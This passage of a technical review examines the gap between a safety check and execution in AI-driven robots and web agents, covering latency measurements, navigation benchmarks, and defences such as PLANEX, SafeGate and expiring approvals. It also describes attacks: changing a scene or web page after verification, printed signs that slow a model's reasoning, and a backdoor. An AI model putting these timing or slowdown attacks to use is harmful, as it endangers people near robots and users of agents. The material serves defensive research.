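Here s is the average staleness with the delay, and s₀ is the staleness without it. I is the number of steps the robot stands still for every H movements. The researchers fit a and b to the results for each task, so a measures how sensitive the task is to stale images and b measures how sensitive it is to pauses.

For setting down the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the staleness from two steps to four and adds two idle steps for every five movements. This gives

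λ = 1 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46

So the robot does about as well on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second as a robot with no delay would do on one moving at 14.6. Stale images account for roughly 70% of that increase and pauses for the rest. For picking up the bowl, a is 0.23 and b is 0.07, which makes λ about 1.26, and stale images account for almost all of the increase. The formula is approximate. For π0.5, its predictions were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at delays left out of the fitting.

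The basket task is the opposite case. Switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% at the same target speed and a delay of 200 milliseconds, even though the images were just as old. A slow robot that misses a moving target may therefore have missed for some reason other than outdated information.

Small tests on a real arm, with five attempts per setting, also suggest that longer delays make a moving target harder to grasp. Every attempt succeeded when the target stood still. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres per second, successful grasps fell from three in five to none as the delay rose from 267 to 467 milliseconds.

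All these figures measure whether the robot finished its task, so a bowl that lands beside the plate counts the same as one that lands on somebody's fingers. The targets also moved slowly, at 10 centimetres per second, a sixteenth of walking speed.

*When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) measured physical harm more directly. The study ran π0.5 on LIBERO tasks and recorded a violation whenever the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons. The robot made ten movements per chunk and kept moving while the VLA computed. Its movements relied on images up to 450 milliseconds old with no delay, and up to 850 milliseconds old with a 400-millisecond delay.

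With the camera in its training position, the 400-millisecond delay raised the share of runs with a violation from 4.5% to 8.0%. With the camera turned 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. If the two effects added up, the share with both would be 25%. In one case, neither the turned camera nor the delay did any harm alone, but together they made the arm sweep across the table, knock a bowl 19 centimetres aside and press down with 201 newtons.

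The objects in these scenes stay put unless the robot touches them, but the robot's arm moved during the delay. A stale image can therefore be dangerous even when nothing else is moving. The evidence comes from one VLA in simulation, but it is a reason to distrust safety tests that test a slow computer and an unfamiliar camera angle separately.

### A city that freezes or keeps moving

Xu and colleagues provide a direct comparison for delays of several seconds. In their benchmark, a robot has to reach a destination in a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles, loose objects, slippery patches and traffic signals. The benchmark has 36 routes on five maps. At each decision, a model that can interpret images receives the robot's view and frames from its previous action, then chooses one of 16 actions: a move of 1, 2 or 4 metres, a turn, or a wait of up to three seconds. The robot moves at 2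 metres per second. A run counts as safe only if the robot arrives without any collision, contact with a hazard or traffic violation.

Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each drove all 36 routes twice in the most crowded version of the city. Both runs of a route began from the same situation, which gave 288 matched pairs. The city froze in one run whenever the model was thinking and moved again when the robot acted, while in the other run it kept moving throughout.

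| | City freezes during thinking | City keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| – while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.31 |
| – while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 |

Safe arrivals fell from 57 out of 288 runs to 2. Even in the frozen city, four runs in five included at least one safety event, and thinking time can't explain those events.

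The robots completed their routes slightly more often in the city that kept moving, even though total collisions rose twelvefold. Only a vehicle collision ended a run early in these trials, and these collisions, the most serious kind, were rarer in the moving city. They account for all the failures, which are the 25 and 17 runs in the last row. A collision with a pedestrian delayed the robot at most, so it could hit one after another and still complete the route.

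### Which collisions come from outdated decisions?

About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was thinking. The robot had no action to carry out at those moments, so it was standing on the pavement when somebody walked into it. Pausing for 19 seconds at a time among pedestrians is a problem, but a different one from acting on an outdated picture.

The 34.31 collisions may involve fewer than 34 people, because the software can count one long contact several times. The simulated pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas many real ones would step around a stationary machine. Multiplying the average number of decisions by the average response time gives about 19 minutes of response time per run, or roughly one recorded contact for every 33 seconds.

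Collisions during action are the closer measure of outdated decisions. They rose from 3.31 to 6.38 per run, a factor of 1.9, with increases for all eight models. Part of this increase comes from the larger number of decisions, since each decision is another chance to hit something. Collisions per decision rose from 0.071 to 0.107, a factor of 1.5. Even this measure is imperfect, because Xu and colleagues also count contacts during the six-second recovery after a collision as collisions during action.

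The models also received different instructions in the two versions. The prompt for the moving city included a warning that long reasoning and long movements increase the danger, and an instruction to prefer safer actions in busy surroundings. The prompt for the frozen city included a statement that nothing would move while the models were thinking. The share of 4-metre moves was 32.7% in the frozen city and 15.2% in the moving one. Shorter moves leave less time for something to go wrong during each action, so the true effect of outdated pictures may be larger than a factor of 1.5. But shorter moves also mean more stops, and therefore more time standing in people's way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison changes both the timing and the instructions.

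None of the eight models had a fast collision-avoidance layer, a separate controller that revises a chosen action in response to newer sensor readings. Many robots do have one, and it can make a large difference. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested a simple collision guard on five navigation agents in a simulator where obstacles block the robot's path. The guard cut the number of steps with a collision by 62–98% and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points.

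A similar guard would probably have prevented many of the 6.38 collisions during action, if the robot had room to stop. A guard that can only veto movements would have done little about the other 34.31, because the robot was already standing still. The results therefore measure how safely a slow model steers a robot on its own, and they probably overstate the danger from a robot with good low-level obstacle avoidance.

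### Does longer thinking pay for itself?

A model that thinks longer acts on an older picture of the scene, but it might make up for this by choosing actions that stay safe for longer. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the models at several levels of reasoning effort in the moving city. Raising the effort from the default to the highest level tested barely changed completion, which went from 94.1% to 94.8%, but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run, and no run was safe.

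The increase came entirely from the thinking periods, where collisions went from 34.3 to 56.1. During action they fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. Claude Fable 5.1 is the extreme case:

| Claude Fable 5.1 | Default effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 5.8 s | 51.9 s |
| Progress per decision | 1.69 m | 1.88 m |
| Collisions while thinking | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| Collisions while acting | 5.4 | 4.2 |

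Thinking time over a whole run grew ninefold, from about 5 minutes to about 45, and the robot progressed 19 centimetres further per decision. Collisions accumulated while the robot waited. An attacker who found a way to prolong the reasoning could cause the same kind of harm.

More surprisingly, Fable had fewer collisions while acting, although its pictures were nine times as old. This may be because the pictures had already lost most of their value at the default setting. In 5.8 seconds a pedestrian can walk 9 metres, more than twice the length of the robot's longest move, so another 46 seconds can hardly make the picture a worse guide to where that person is. The extra thinking could still help with things that stay in place, such as kerbs and buildings.

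Not all other models fit this pattern. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's response time rose from 7.7 to 14.6 seconds, and its collisions during action rose from 8.0 to 17.0. Claude Sonnet 5's response time rose from 5.2 to 24.2 seconds, but its collisions during action fell from 8.9 to 1.8. With 36 runs per setting, some of these differences may be chance, but response time alone clearly does not determine how safely a robot acts.

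A training experiment in the same city supports this. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded runs by an expert program and by an earlier version of the trained model. They compared it with the same model without this training, using a three-second delay for both. On unfamiliar maps with fewer pedestrians, training reduced collisions from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 metres of progress. The trained model covered 2.94 metres per decision instead of 0.62, so it stopped less often over the same distance. It also had far fewer collisions while moving. A robot can thus learn to cope with a gap of a few seconds, at least in a simulator where it can practise on similar streets.

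### Benchmarks in which the scene waits

Many safety tests for robot-controlling models have no gap, because the scene doesn't change while the model answers. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can judge from a single picture if an instruction is safe to carry out. Each picture comes with a safe instruction, such as lighting a candle on the coffee table, and an unsafe one, such as lighting it and putting it on the windowsill beside the curtains. The 13 models in the main comparison judged both instructions correctly for only 24.1% of the pictures on average. This is a serious weakness even without a gap, since such a model could approve a dangerous action that the robot carries out instantly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover control during execution or risks that build up over time.

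Testing a model on a sequence of pictures has the same limitation. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,092 decisions based on a single image and 540 based on two to eight frames in order. The frames let a model detect that a spill is spreading or that a grasp has failed. But the scene doesn't change after the last frame, so a model's score is the same whether it takes a second or a minute to answer.

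Xu and colleagues point out that another benchmark, ReactHuman, pauses its simulation during each decision even though it tests reactions to household hazards. The pause lets researchers study the quality of decisions separately from their speed, but the resulting ranking can be misleading when used to choose a model for a real robot. In the frozen city, Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions, with 1.22 per run. In the moving city it had 36.64, nearly twice as many as Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4.6 went from 2.69, one of the lowest counts, to 78.36, the highest.

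*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark most like the pan robot's plan check. A model receives a complete description of a household scene and writes the whole plan at once. A text-based simulator then runs the plan and checks for hazards before every action, so it can catch a hazard that arises partway through, such as putting a metal spoon in the microwave. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced plans that were both successful and safe in 78.19% of tasks.

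In this simulator the scene changes only when the robot acts, so a plan can't go out of date. Farag and colleagues also let models alternate between planning and acting, and found no significant improvement. They suggest this is because all the relevant information is available at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about homes, where the main reason to look again is that somebody may have come in.

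The longest gap in the table of distances is the least studied of the three. VLALagBench covers delays of up to a quarter of a second in its main experiments, and the models in the simulated city choose one action at a time, without an approved plan that could go out of date. To measure the loss of safety for the pan robot, researchers would have to approve a plan, let a person walk in or swap the pan at a chosen moment, and count how often the robot carries on.

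## Can an attacker use the gap on purpose?

In the pan example, the child ran in by chance, and someone put a salad bowl on the trivet because it was free. An attacker would choose both the change and its timing, and could pick a combination that rarely happens by accident.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be able to change the scene during the gap but does not need access to the robot's software. Anyone who can enter the kitchen can make such a change, and so can most of the staff in a warehouse.

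The attacker also needs a rough idea of when the check happens. A change made before second 0 would appear in the snapshot, so the checker could reject the plan. After that, the attacker has until second 25 to swap the pan and until second 45 to block the trivet. Someone in the room can judge the timing fairly well, because a robot that has set off for the stove is probably following an approved plan. If the robot checks again along the way, the attacker has to act after the latest check.

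Finally, the change has to matter to the plan. Moving a chair into an empty corner achieves nothing. Swapping the pan for one full of hot oil changes a binding, and calling someone to the table breaks the rule about people near a hot pan. Blocking the trivet is less useful to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because the last step would fail.

### How this differs from deceiving the sensors

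Most research on attacking robots is about feeding them false information. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts such attacks by the first part of the system that the attacker corrupts. A patch that makes the camera image misleading is an attack on the sensors. If the camera works but someone forges an entry in the scene graph, the attack is on the world state. A printed sign that the robot reads correctly but wrongly obeys is an attack on the physical environment.

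A swapped pan doesn't clearly fit this scheme, because every component may work as designed. The image from second 0 is accurate, the scene record matches it, the checker applies the rules correctly and the arm carries out the plan. The robot still picks up the wrong pan because the image is out of date by the time the arm moves.

Defences against false information therefore don't help much. The pan robot's checker already had correct information, and a digital signature proving that the picture came from the robot's own camera would be genuine. These defences would help more against other threats. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) presents an attack that alters the text describing the surroundings to a robot's planner, and protecting that text from tampering would block it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "predictive safety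 illusion", in which a model used as a safety checker makes a confident but wrong prediction, so that a dangerous action appears safe. Feeding the checker correct information would remove one cause of this.

A time stamp would be more useful. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend labeling each piece of information with a time stamp, its source and what it is allowed to influence. The robot could then refuse to act on information that is too old.

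### Ten agents on pages that change

The most complete measurements of a deliberate attack on the gap come from web browsers. Jiang and colleagues studied a single step in which an agent looks at a page, decides what to do and clicks, rather than the interval between two software calls that Lilienthal and Hong studied.

In this threat model, the attacker runs a website that the agent visits, perhaps because it appeared in search results, and can change anything on its pages. The attacker cannot tamper with the agent, its model or its instructions, and doesn't hide commands in the page. The site must keep working normally for human visitors. An attack succeeds if the agent's action, when it reaches the changed page, has the effect the attacker intended.

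The gap gives an attacker plenty of time. Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on ten desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for Android phones.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that they built and five real websites. They divided the changes into three kinds:

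| What changes | Example | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent has decided to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, whose limit is $600, has decided to buy | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three resisted the five layout cases but failed in the remaining nine. In total, the agents failed in 125 of 140 combinations of agent and case.

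The three more resistant agents select a button by its identity in the page's code. The others click on a position on the screen, so they hit whatever is there when the click arrives. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's code but still clicks by position, and it also failed the layout cases. Selecting by identity, like using a file descriptor, gives no protection if the target stays the same but the price beside it changes.

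These three kinds of change closely match those in the kitchen. A pop-up over a link changes a binding, a price above the limit breaks a rule, and an expired password removes a precondition.

The failure counts show how widespread the fault is, but not how much damage an attacker could do. Jiang and colleagues scored whether an agent acted on an outdated page, not what happened afterward. The tests on real websites involved no attacker. For example, the promotions on eBay's home page rotate by themselves, and in two other cases the agent's only mistake was to report a share or Bitcoin price that was a few seconds old. The expiring-state result comes from only two cases.

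### A check just before the click

Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed in every case. When the agent observes a page, the software starts logging changes to the page's elements, text and layout, but not purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Immediately before the click, it checks the log. If the log contains any changes, the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

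The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted the defence as failed if the attack worked even once. The share of cases in which the attack worked fell from 100% to 0%, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions brought no measurable improvement, because the agent still chose its click from an old observation.

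The check and the click remain separate operations, with about 0.13 seconds between them. This vulnerable period is about 77 times shorter than the ten seconds of planning. It is also harder to time an attack for, because planning time varies and the attacker cannot see when planning ends.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the attacker's chances with a simple model. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be any value between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining window lasts *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than the range of planning times, a single change to the page falls into the window with a probability of at most

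*w*/(*b* − *a*).

They estimated that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.13/5, or 2.6%. That would be about 26 successes in 1,000 trials, but the attack succeeded only twice in 1,000 when they changed the page at a fixed time of 13 seconds, and three times in 1,000 when they changed it at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. Unlike in the model, real planning times have no strict limits and the window varies in length.

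An attack that succeeds 0.2% of the time poses little risk to a single user, but an attacker who runs a website can try it on every agent that visits. After 350 independent attempts, the attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success.

The defence can also stop legitimate actions. Since any logged change cancels the click, a refreshed advertisement could interrupt an ordinary purchase. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not evaluate how often it happens. An attacker could also exploit it by constantly changing the page to keep the agent from completing its task, which is one of the attacker goals in their threat model.

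### From a web page to a room

Robots have the same basic weakness, since they also decide slowly while their surroundings can change. The written warning would probably fail for them too, because telling a language model to watch out for people does not show it who has entered since the last picture.

The attacker's control of the scene carries over least from web pages to robots. A script can alter a page within milliseconds, from another country, and repeat the change for every visitor. In a kitchen, someone usually has to be present, swapping a pan takes several seconds, and the robot's camera or a family member may see it. The attacker may also get only one attempt. Software-controlled lights, doors and appliances are exceptions, because someone with access to them could change part of the room remotely.

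In other respects, a robot is an easier target than a browser agent. A website's owner has to guess when the agent will click, but a person in the kitchen can see the robot set off. A click is also nearly instant, so a check just before it leaves an attacker only 0.13 seconds. A person can step into the pan robot's path at any time during the 15 seconds it takes to cross the room.

Detecting the change is also harder for a robot. A browser can report changes anywhere on the page, even off screen, but a robot's cameras record only what is in view. If somebody puts a bowl on the trivet behind the robot while it is facing the stove, its scene record stays the same, and a log of changes to that record would be empty.

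### Making the gap longer

An attacker who needs more time can try to slow the robot's decisions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so making that reasoning longer delays the answer. Even if the answer stays the same, the delay can make the robot act on an older picture.

In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested whether readable text in a camera's view could cause such a delay. They assumed an attacker who can put up a sign but cannot alter the model, its instructions or the camera. They added each of four texts to 3,000 road images and asked three vision-language models for a brief driving decision. For every image, they compared response times with and without the text, using the median of three runs.

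They also printed a text on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from a camera in an office. The table shows how many times longer the models took to respond:

| Model | Text added to road images | Printed sign in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11 | 2.06 |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 | 4.74 |

The largest figure, 6.96, overstates what an attacker could expect against an unfamiliar model, because it comes from Gemma3, which Han and colleagues had used to find the texts. On the road images, the highest figure for a model not used in the search was 3.11. The office result of 4.74 also comes from a model not used in the search, but it was measured on a single static scene with three repetitions. In a separate test on 100 images, response times with random text were 0.97 to 1.04 times the normal value, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain the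 delay.

In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the image contained random text and 47.7 seconds when it contained one of the attack texts. A person can walk about 63 metres in the extra 39.5 seconds.

A slower model does not lengthen the whole gap by the same factor, because the robot's movements take as long as before. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of slowdown attacks, express this with a formula. If a stage normally takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *A* times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

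1 + *f*(*A* − 1).

The pan robot puts the pan down at second 45, and its model takes eight seconds to write the plan, so *f* is 8/45. If a sign slowed the model by a factor of 4.74, the gap would grow by a factor of 1 + 0.178 × 3.74 ≈ 1.66, from 45 to 75 seconds. The gap before the robot grasps the pan would grow from 25 to 55 seconds, which would give an attacker who needs 40 seconds enough time to fetch another pan and swap it in.

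The length of the gap between verification and execution matters more for a deliberate change than for ordinary traffic. Pedestrians in the simulated city keep moving, so a picture of them is soon out of date anyway. A pan stays on its burner until somebody moves it, so each extra second before execution gives an attacker a better chance to move it.

An expiry time on approvals would limit this. Suppose the pan robot discards any approval that would be more than 60 seconds old when it puts the pan down. The attacker can then add at most 15 seconds, which is a 2.9-fold slowdown of the eight-second planning stage. Of the three models, only Kimi-VL is slowed by more than that by the printed sign. If the delay exceeds the limit, the robot discards the approval, so the attacker can't extend the gap further but can still keep dinner from arriving. Gu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in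 other systems, where a time limit turns delay into lost or incomplete results.

Han and colleagues suggest limiting the reasoning itself and switching to a shorter procedure or a smaller model when time is running out. According to Gu and colleagues, only a limit that the surrounding software enforces can guarantee a maximum. Instructing the model to reason briefly may save time on average, but the model can still exceed the maximum.

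None of this shows a slowdown harming a robot. The office camera stood on a robotic vehicle, but Han and colleagues measured only response times and state that they did not attack a real robotic system. Gu and colleagues surveyed attacks on robots that use VLAs. Most of these attacks stop the robot or make it act wrongly, with no measurement showing that it computes for longer. For example, an attack called FreezeVLA made VLAs stop acting in 76.2% of cases on average, but its results include no measured slowdown. The survey found only one attack on an embodied system that met its standard, a hidden trigger that made driving models produce abnormally long answers.

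Backdoor attacks, which plant hidden behaviour in a model during training, have also targeted the period within an action chunk when the robot moves without looking again. *SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation.

### What researchers have shown on robots

No published experiment appears to have deliberately changed the scene after a robot's plan passed verification. Even for software agents, this research is new. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on check-to-use flaws, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues.

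The closest example involving robots is *EnvTrap* (2026). Its attacker may observe a scene and move the objects in it, but may not add new ones, tamper with the cameras, change the instruction or make the task impossible. In simulation and in real-world tests, these rearrangements led robots to carry out hazardous actions.

However, the attacker in *EnvTrap* rearranges the objects before execution begins, and the attack does not depend on an outdated check. It exploits robots that don't foresee what a familiar action will do in the new arrangement. A new picture of the scene might not protect such a robot, but it could protect the pan robot if the checker recognised the new danger.

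The wider literature also concentrates on other targets. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 attack records up to August 2026. Of these, 29 involve perception, 29 involve the interface through which a model issues actions, and only four involve the robot's record of the world, with some counted in more than one category. The examples they discuss in this last category use forged or poisoned information, and none relies on accurate information becoming outdated. They stress that such counts measure researchers' attention and are a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

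The claim that an attacker could exploit the gap in the pan robot is therefore an inference, but each part of it has support. RoboGuard's theorem covers only the constraints derived from the scene as recorded at the time of the check. Planning and movement take tens of seconds, during which the scene can change. Browser agents with a similar gap act on outdated pages unless something checks the page again.

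How often the attack would work is much less clear. A robot that compares the pan on the burner with an earlier image might reject a substitute, and a collision guard might stop the robot before it reached a child. All ten of Jiang and colleagues' agents failed without comparable safeguards, so their failure rate is not an estimate for robots.

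## Does checking again before each action close the gap?

A single check at second 0 comes 25 seconds before the grasp and 45 seconds before the robot puts the pan down, so the robot could check again at those moments. This idea is more than fifty years old. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, pushed boxes from room to room using plans made by a program called STRIPS. Before each action, another program, PLANEX, tested whether the rest of the plan could still work.

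### Shakey's table

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described the first version of PLANEX. STRIPS worked from an early kind of scene record, a list of logical statements about rooms, doors and boxes. For each action, it listed the preconditions, the statements the action makes true and the statements it removes. To find a plan, STRIPS had to prove that every action's preconditions would hold when that action began. The finished proof therefore showed what each step needed and which earlier step provided it.

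From this proof PLANEX computed a set of conditions for each point in the plan, which Fikes calls a kernel. If everything in the kernel is true and the actions work as described, the rest of the plan will succeed. The program starts with the conditions for a finished task and works backwards. With Pᵢ for the preconditions of action i and Aᵢ for the statements that it makes true, the kernel before action i is

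Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ).

For the pan, suppose that the last two steps have the extra precondition that nobody is near. Before `goto(table)`, the robot needs that step's own preconditions (burner off, nobody near) and everything that the last step needs except being at the table, which `goto(table)` will bring about. The whole table looks like this:

| Point in the plan | What must be true for the rest to work |
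|---|---|
| Before `goto(stove)` | pan on stove, gripper empty, trivet free, nobody near |
| Before `switch_off(burner)` | at stove, pan on stove, gripper empty, trivet free, nobody near |
| Before `grasp(pan)` | at stove, burner off, pan on stove, gripper empty, trivet free, nobody near |
| Before `goto(table)` | holding pan, burner off, trivet free, nobody near |
| Before `place(pan, trivet)` | at table, holding pan, burner off, trivet free, nobody near |
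| Finished | pan on trivet, burner off |

Only the last step uses the trivet, but "trivet free" appears in every row above the finish because no earlier step can make it true. If somebody puts the salad bowl on the trivet at second 20 and the robot's cameras see it, the test at second 25 fails while the gripper is still empty. A test of only the grasp's own preconditions would have passed, and the robot would have found the trivet occupied after it had picked up the hot pan.

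PLANEX reads such a table from the bottom up and acts on the first row that is entirely true. If someone has already switched the burner off, the robot goes straight to the grasp. If the pan slips out of the gripper and stays on the stove, the grasp row is true again and the robot repeats the step. When no row is true, STRIPS looks for a new plan with each row as a possible goal, since a few extra actions are often enough to return to the old plan. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) note that replanning after every action would remove many of these problems, but they reject it because it would take too much computation.

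All these tests check the stored record, which can be wrong. In an example from Fikes, the robot has to push three boxes together. Its record has one box in the wrong place, omits another and lists a closed door as open. The conditions for setting off are true in the record, so the robot sets off and bumps into the unrecorded box. It takes a picture, adds the box to the record and tries again. Later it discovers that the door is closed only when it gets there, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors. PLANEX recovers well from each surprise, but a robot carrying a hot pan must detect a child before it bumps into one.

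The check could also miss a swapped pan. The 1972 version of PLANEX replaces the names of particular objects with variables where it can, so the robot can use any suitable object. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that intends to push a box to a window, finds a different box already there and uses that one. This substitution is sensible for boxes, but a plan that calls for "any pan on the stove" would also let the robot use one full of hot oil.

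### Guards, invariants and a halt that stays

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) present SafeGate, which applies the same idea to safety rules. Its first three stages screen the user's command. In the first, a language model lists possible hazards. The second matches them to templates written by people, and the third uses fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask the user for missing information.

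For each accepted command, SafeGate compiles a contract with three kinds of condition. A guard must be true before a particular action, an invariant must be true in every state, and an abort condition stops the robot as soon as it becomes true. The pan contract might have "burner off" as a guard on `goto(table)`, "no person within 1.5 metres of a hot object in the gripper" as an invariant, and "a person within half a metre of a hot object in the gripper" as an abort condition.

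SafeGate then simulates the plan symbolically before the robot moves. Starting from the scene record, it applies the expected effects of each action and tests the contract in each state. A state includes the positions of the robot and objects, what the gripper holds, which things are hot or sharp, how far away the recorded people are, which doors are open, and which appliances are on. The five pan steps give six states, including the starting state. If the plan fails, SafeGate allows a limited number of repairs before it rejects the command. Like any check on a snapshot, the simulation includes only the people in the initial scene record.

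The last stage runs during execution. Before each action, a monitor tests the guards and abort conditions against the current scene, and after each action it tests the invariants and abort conditions. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every further action, so even a planner under an attacker's control can't restart the robot.

This strictness can also cause problems. If a child comes within half a metre of the pan at second 28, the monitor halts the robot at second 30, at the stove with the pan in its gripper. Putting the pan back on the stove would probably be the best response, but the monitor rejects that too. An invariant is also supposed to hold in every state, but the monitor checks only the states between actions, so it checks nothing between seconds 30 and 45, while the robot crosses the room.

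Most of the published evidence for SafeGate concerns how it screens commands. Obi and colleagues ran its first three stages on 230 written tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and the rest were ambiguous. SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones, while RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe ones. In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks before they began, so those tasks did not test its monitor. The researchers also ran the monitor on a real robot, but they report only qualitative results. They call the invariants a useful shield but do not give the number of trials, the number of violations caught or missed, or the reaction times.

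### What could a robot fuse?

Checking again helps only if the system knows which facts to check. Lilienthal and Hong measured this for software agents with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each with at least two tool calls. They reviewed the tasks by hand and found 56 in which a later call relies on something that an earlier call read and that might change between the two calls.

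Automatic detection did much worse. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and listed the pairs that could form a check and a use, and a monitor then looked for those pairs in the agent's calls. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to a lack of context, because the detector was given neither the user's request nor the plan. Their fused tool calls, which shrink the window to 0.07 seconds, depend on the same detector to find the pairs to fuse. When they combined detection, fusing and a rewritten request that discourages risky plans, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%.

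A robot could combine its last check and the movement that follows in a single skill. A skill such as `grasp_if_unchanged(pan)` would take a new picture, compare the pan with the one in the approved plan, and close the gripper if they match, without consulting the language model in between. This would make an attack much harder, because the attacker would have to swap the pans after the last picture and before the gripper closes.

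Fusing suits actions with a short decisive moment, such as closing the gripper, pressing a button or releasing the pan over the trivet. It helps little with carrying, pouring and driving, which have no such moment.

### How long does an approval last?

An approval could expire after a set time, and the robot would then have to check again. To choose that time, an engineer would have to know how quickly approvals go out of date. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated computer systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a network of connected devices and an online marketplace that repairs its own faults. None of the five is a robot and nobody attacks them, but the method could be used on recordings from a robot.

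The researchers take an action from a recorded run and let a fixed set of rules judge whether it was admissible at that step. They then keep the action, substitute the situation recorded K steps later, and apply the same rules again. If the answer has gone from yes to no, the approval has expired. They count an approval's age from the observation and not from the verdict, just as check time does here. If Δ seconds pass between observation and action and the system takes one control step every T seconds, then

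K = ⌈Δ/T⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A delay of 2 seconds with a step every quarter of a second gives K = 8.

After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had expired, depending on the system. Age alone was a poor guide to how often verdicts changed. In the device network, about 48% of verdicts had flipped in either direction after one step, and the share changed little with longer waits. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. A single expiry time would therefore be too long for some approvals and needlessly short for others.

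Shraga and colleagues instead give each approval its own horizon. In simplified form, leaving out an upper limit and a safeguard against division by zero, it is

horizon = margin / recent change per step.

The margin is how far the situation is from breaking the rule. The recent change is a running average in which the newest change counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%. If the action would come later than the horizon allows, the system uses a fallback instead. This cut expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. In the device network, the only system where the researchers measured the effect on performance, the score was −960, as good as without the safeguard. A fixed deadline lowered the score to −1200, so simple expiry rules, such as the 60-second limit considered for the pan robot, might also reduce performance.

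These approvals came from the rules, so all were correct when given. When four language models acted as judges in the device network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were invalid eight steps later. These percentages include approvals that were wrong from the start.

For the pan, the margin could be a distance. Suppose people must stay 1.5 metres away, the robot measures distances four times a second, and a child is sitting 4.5 metres from the pan, which leaves a margin of 3 metres. If the child fidgets by about a centimetre per measurement, the horizon is 300 steps, or 75 seconds, and the 15-second carry can go ahead. The child then gets up and walks towards the pan at 1.6 metres per second, which is 40 centimetres per measurement. One measurement later, the margin is 2.6 metres and the running average has risen to only 4.9 centimetres, so the horizon is still 13 seconds, although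 the child will reach the 1.5-metre limit in 1.6 seconds.

Shraga and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call the horizon a heuristic, not a guarantee. An average that reacts faster would help with the seated child, but not with one still in the hall, because the robot has no distance to that child from which to compute a margin.

### Approvals tied to a scene

An approval could be tied to the scene itself instead of to time, which is only a stand-in for change. The simplest way would be to number the versions of the scene record and cancel the approval whenever the number goes up. The browser defence that cancels a click after any logged change to the page works much like this. In a home, this would be too disruptive because the robot would need a new approval every time the cat moved.

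A more practical approval would list the entries it depends on, such as the pan, the burner, the trivet and the route. It would also have to depend on nobody being in the kitchen. No entry in the record represents that condition, so the approval would need to cover the whole list of people, and adding anyone to that list would cancel it.

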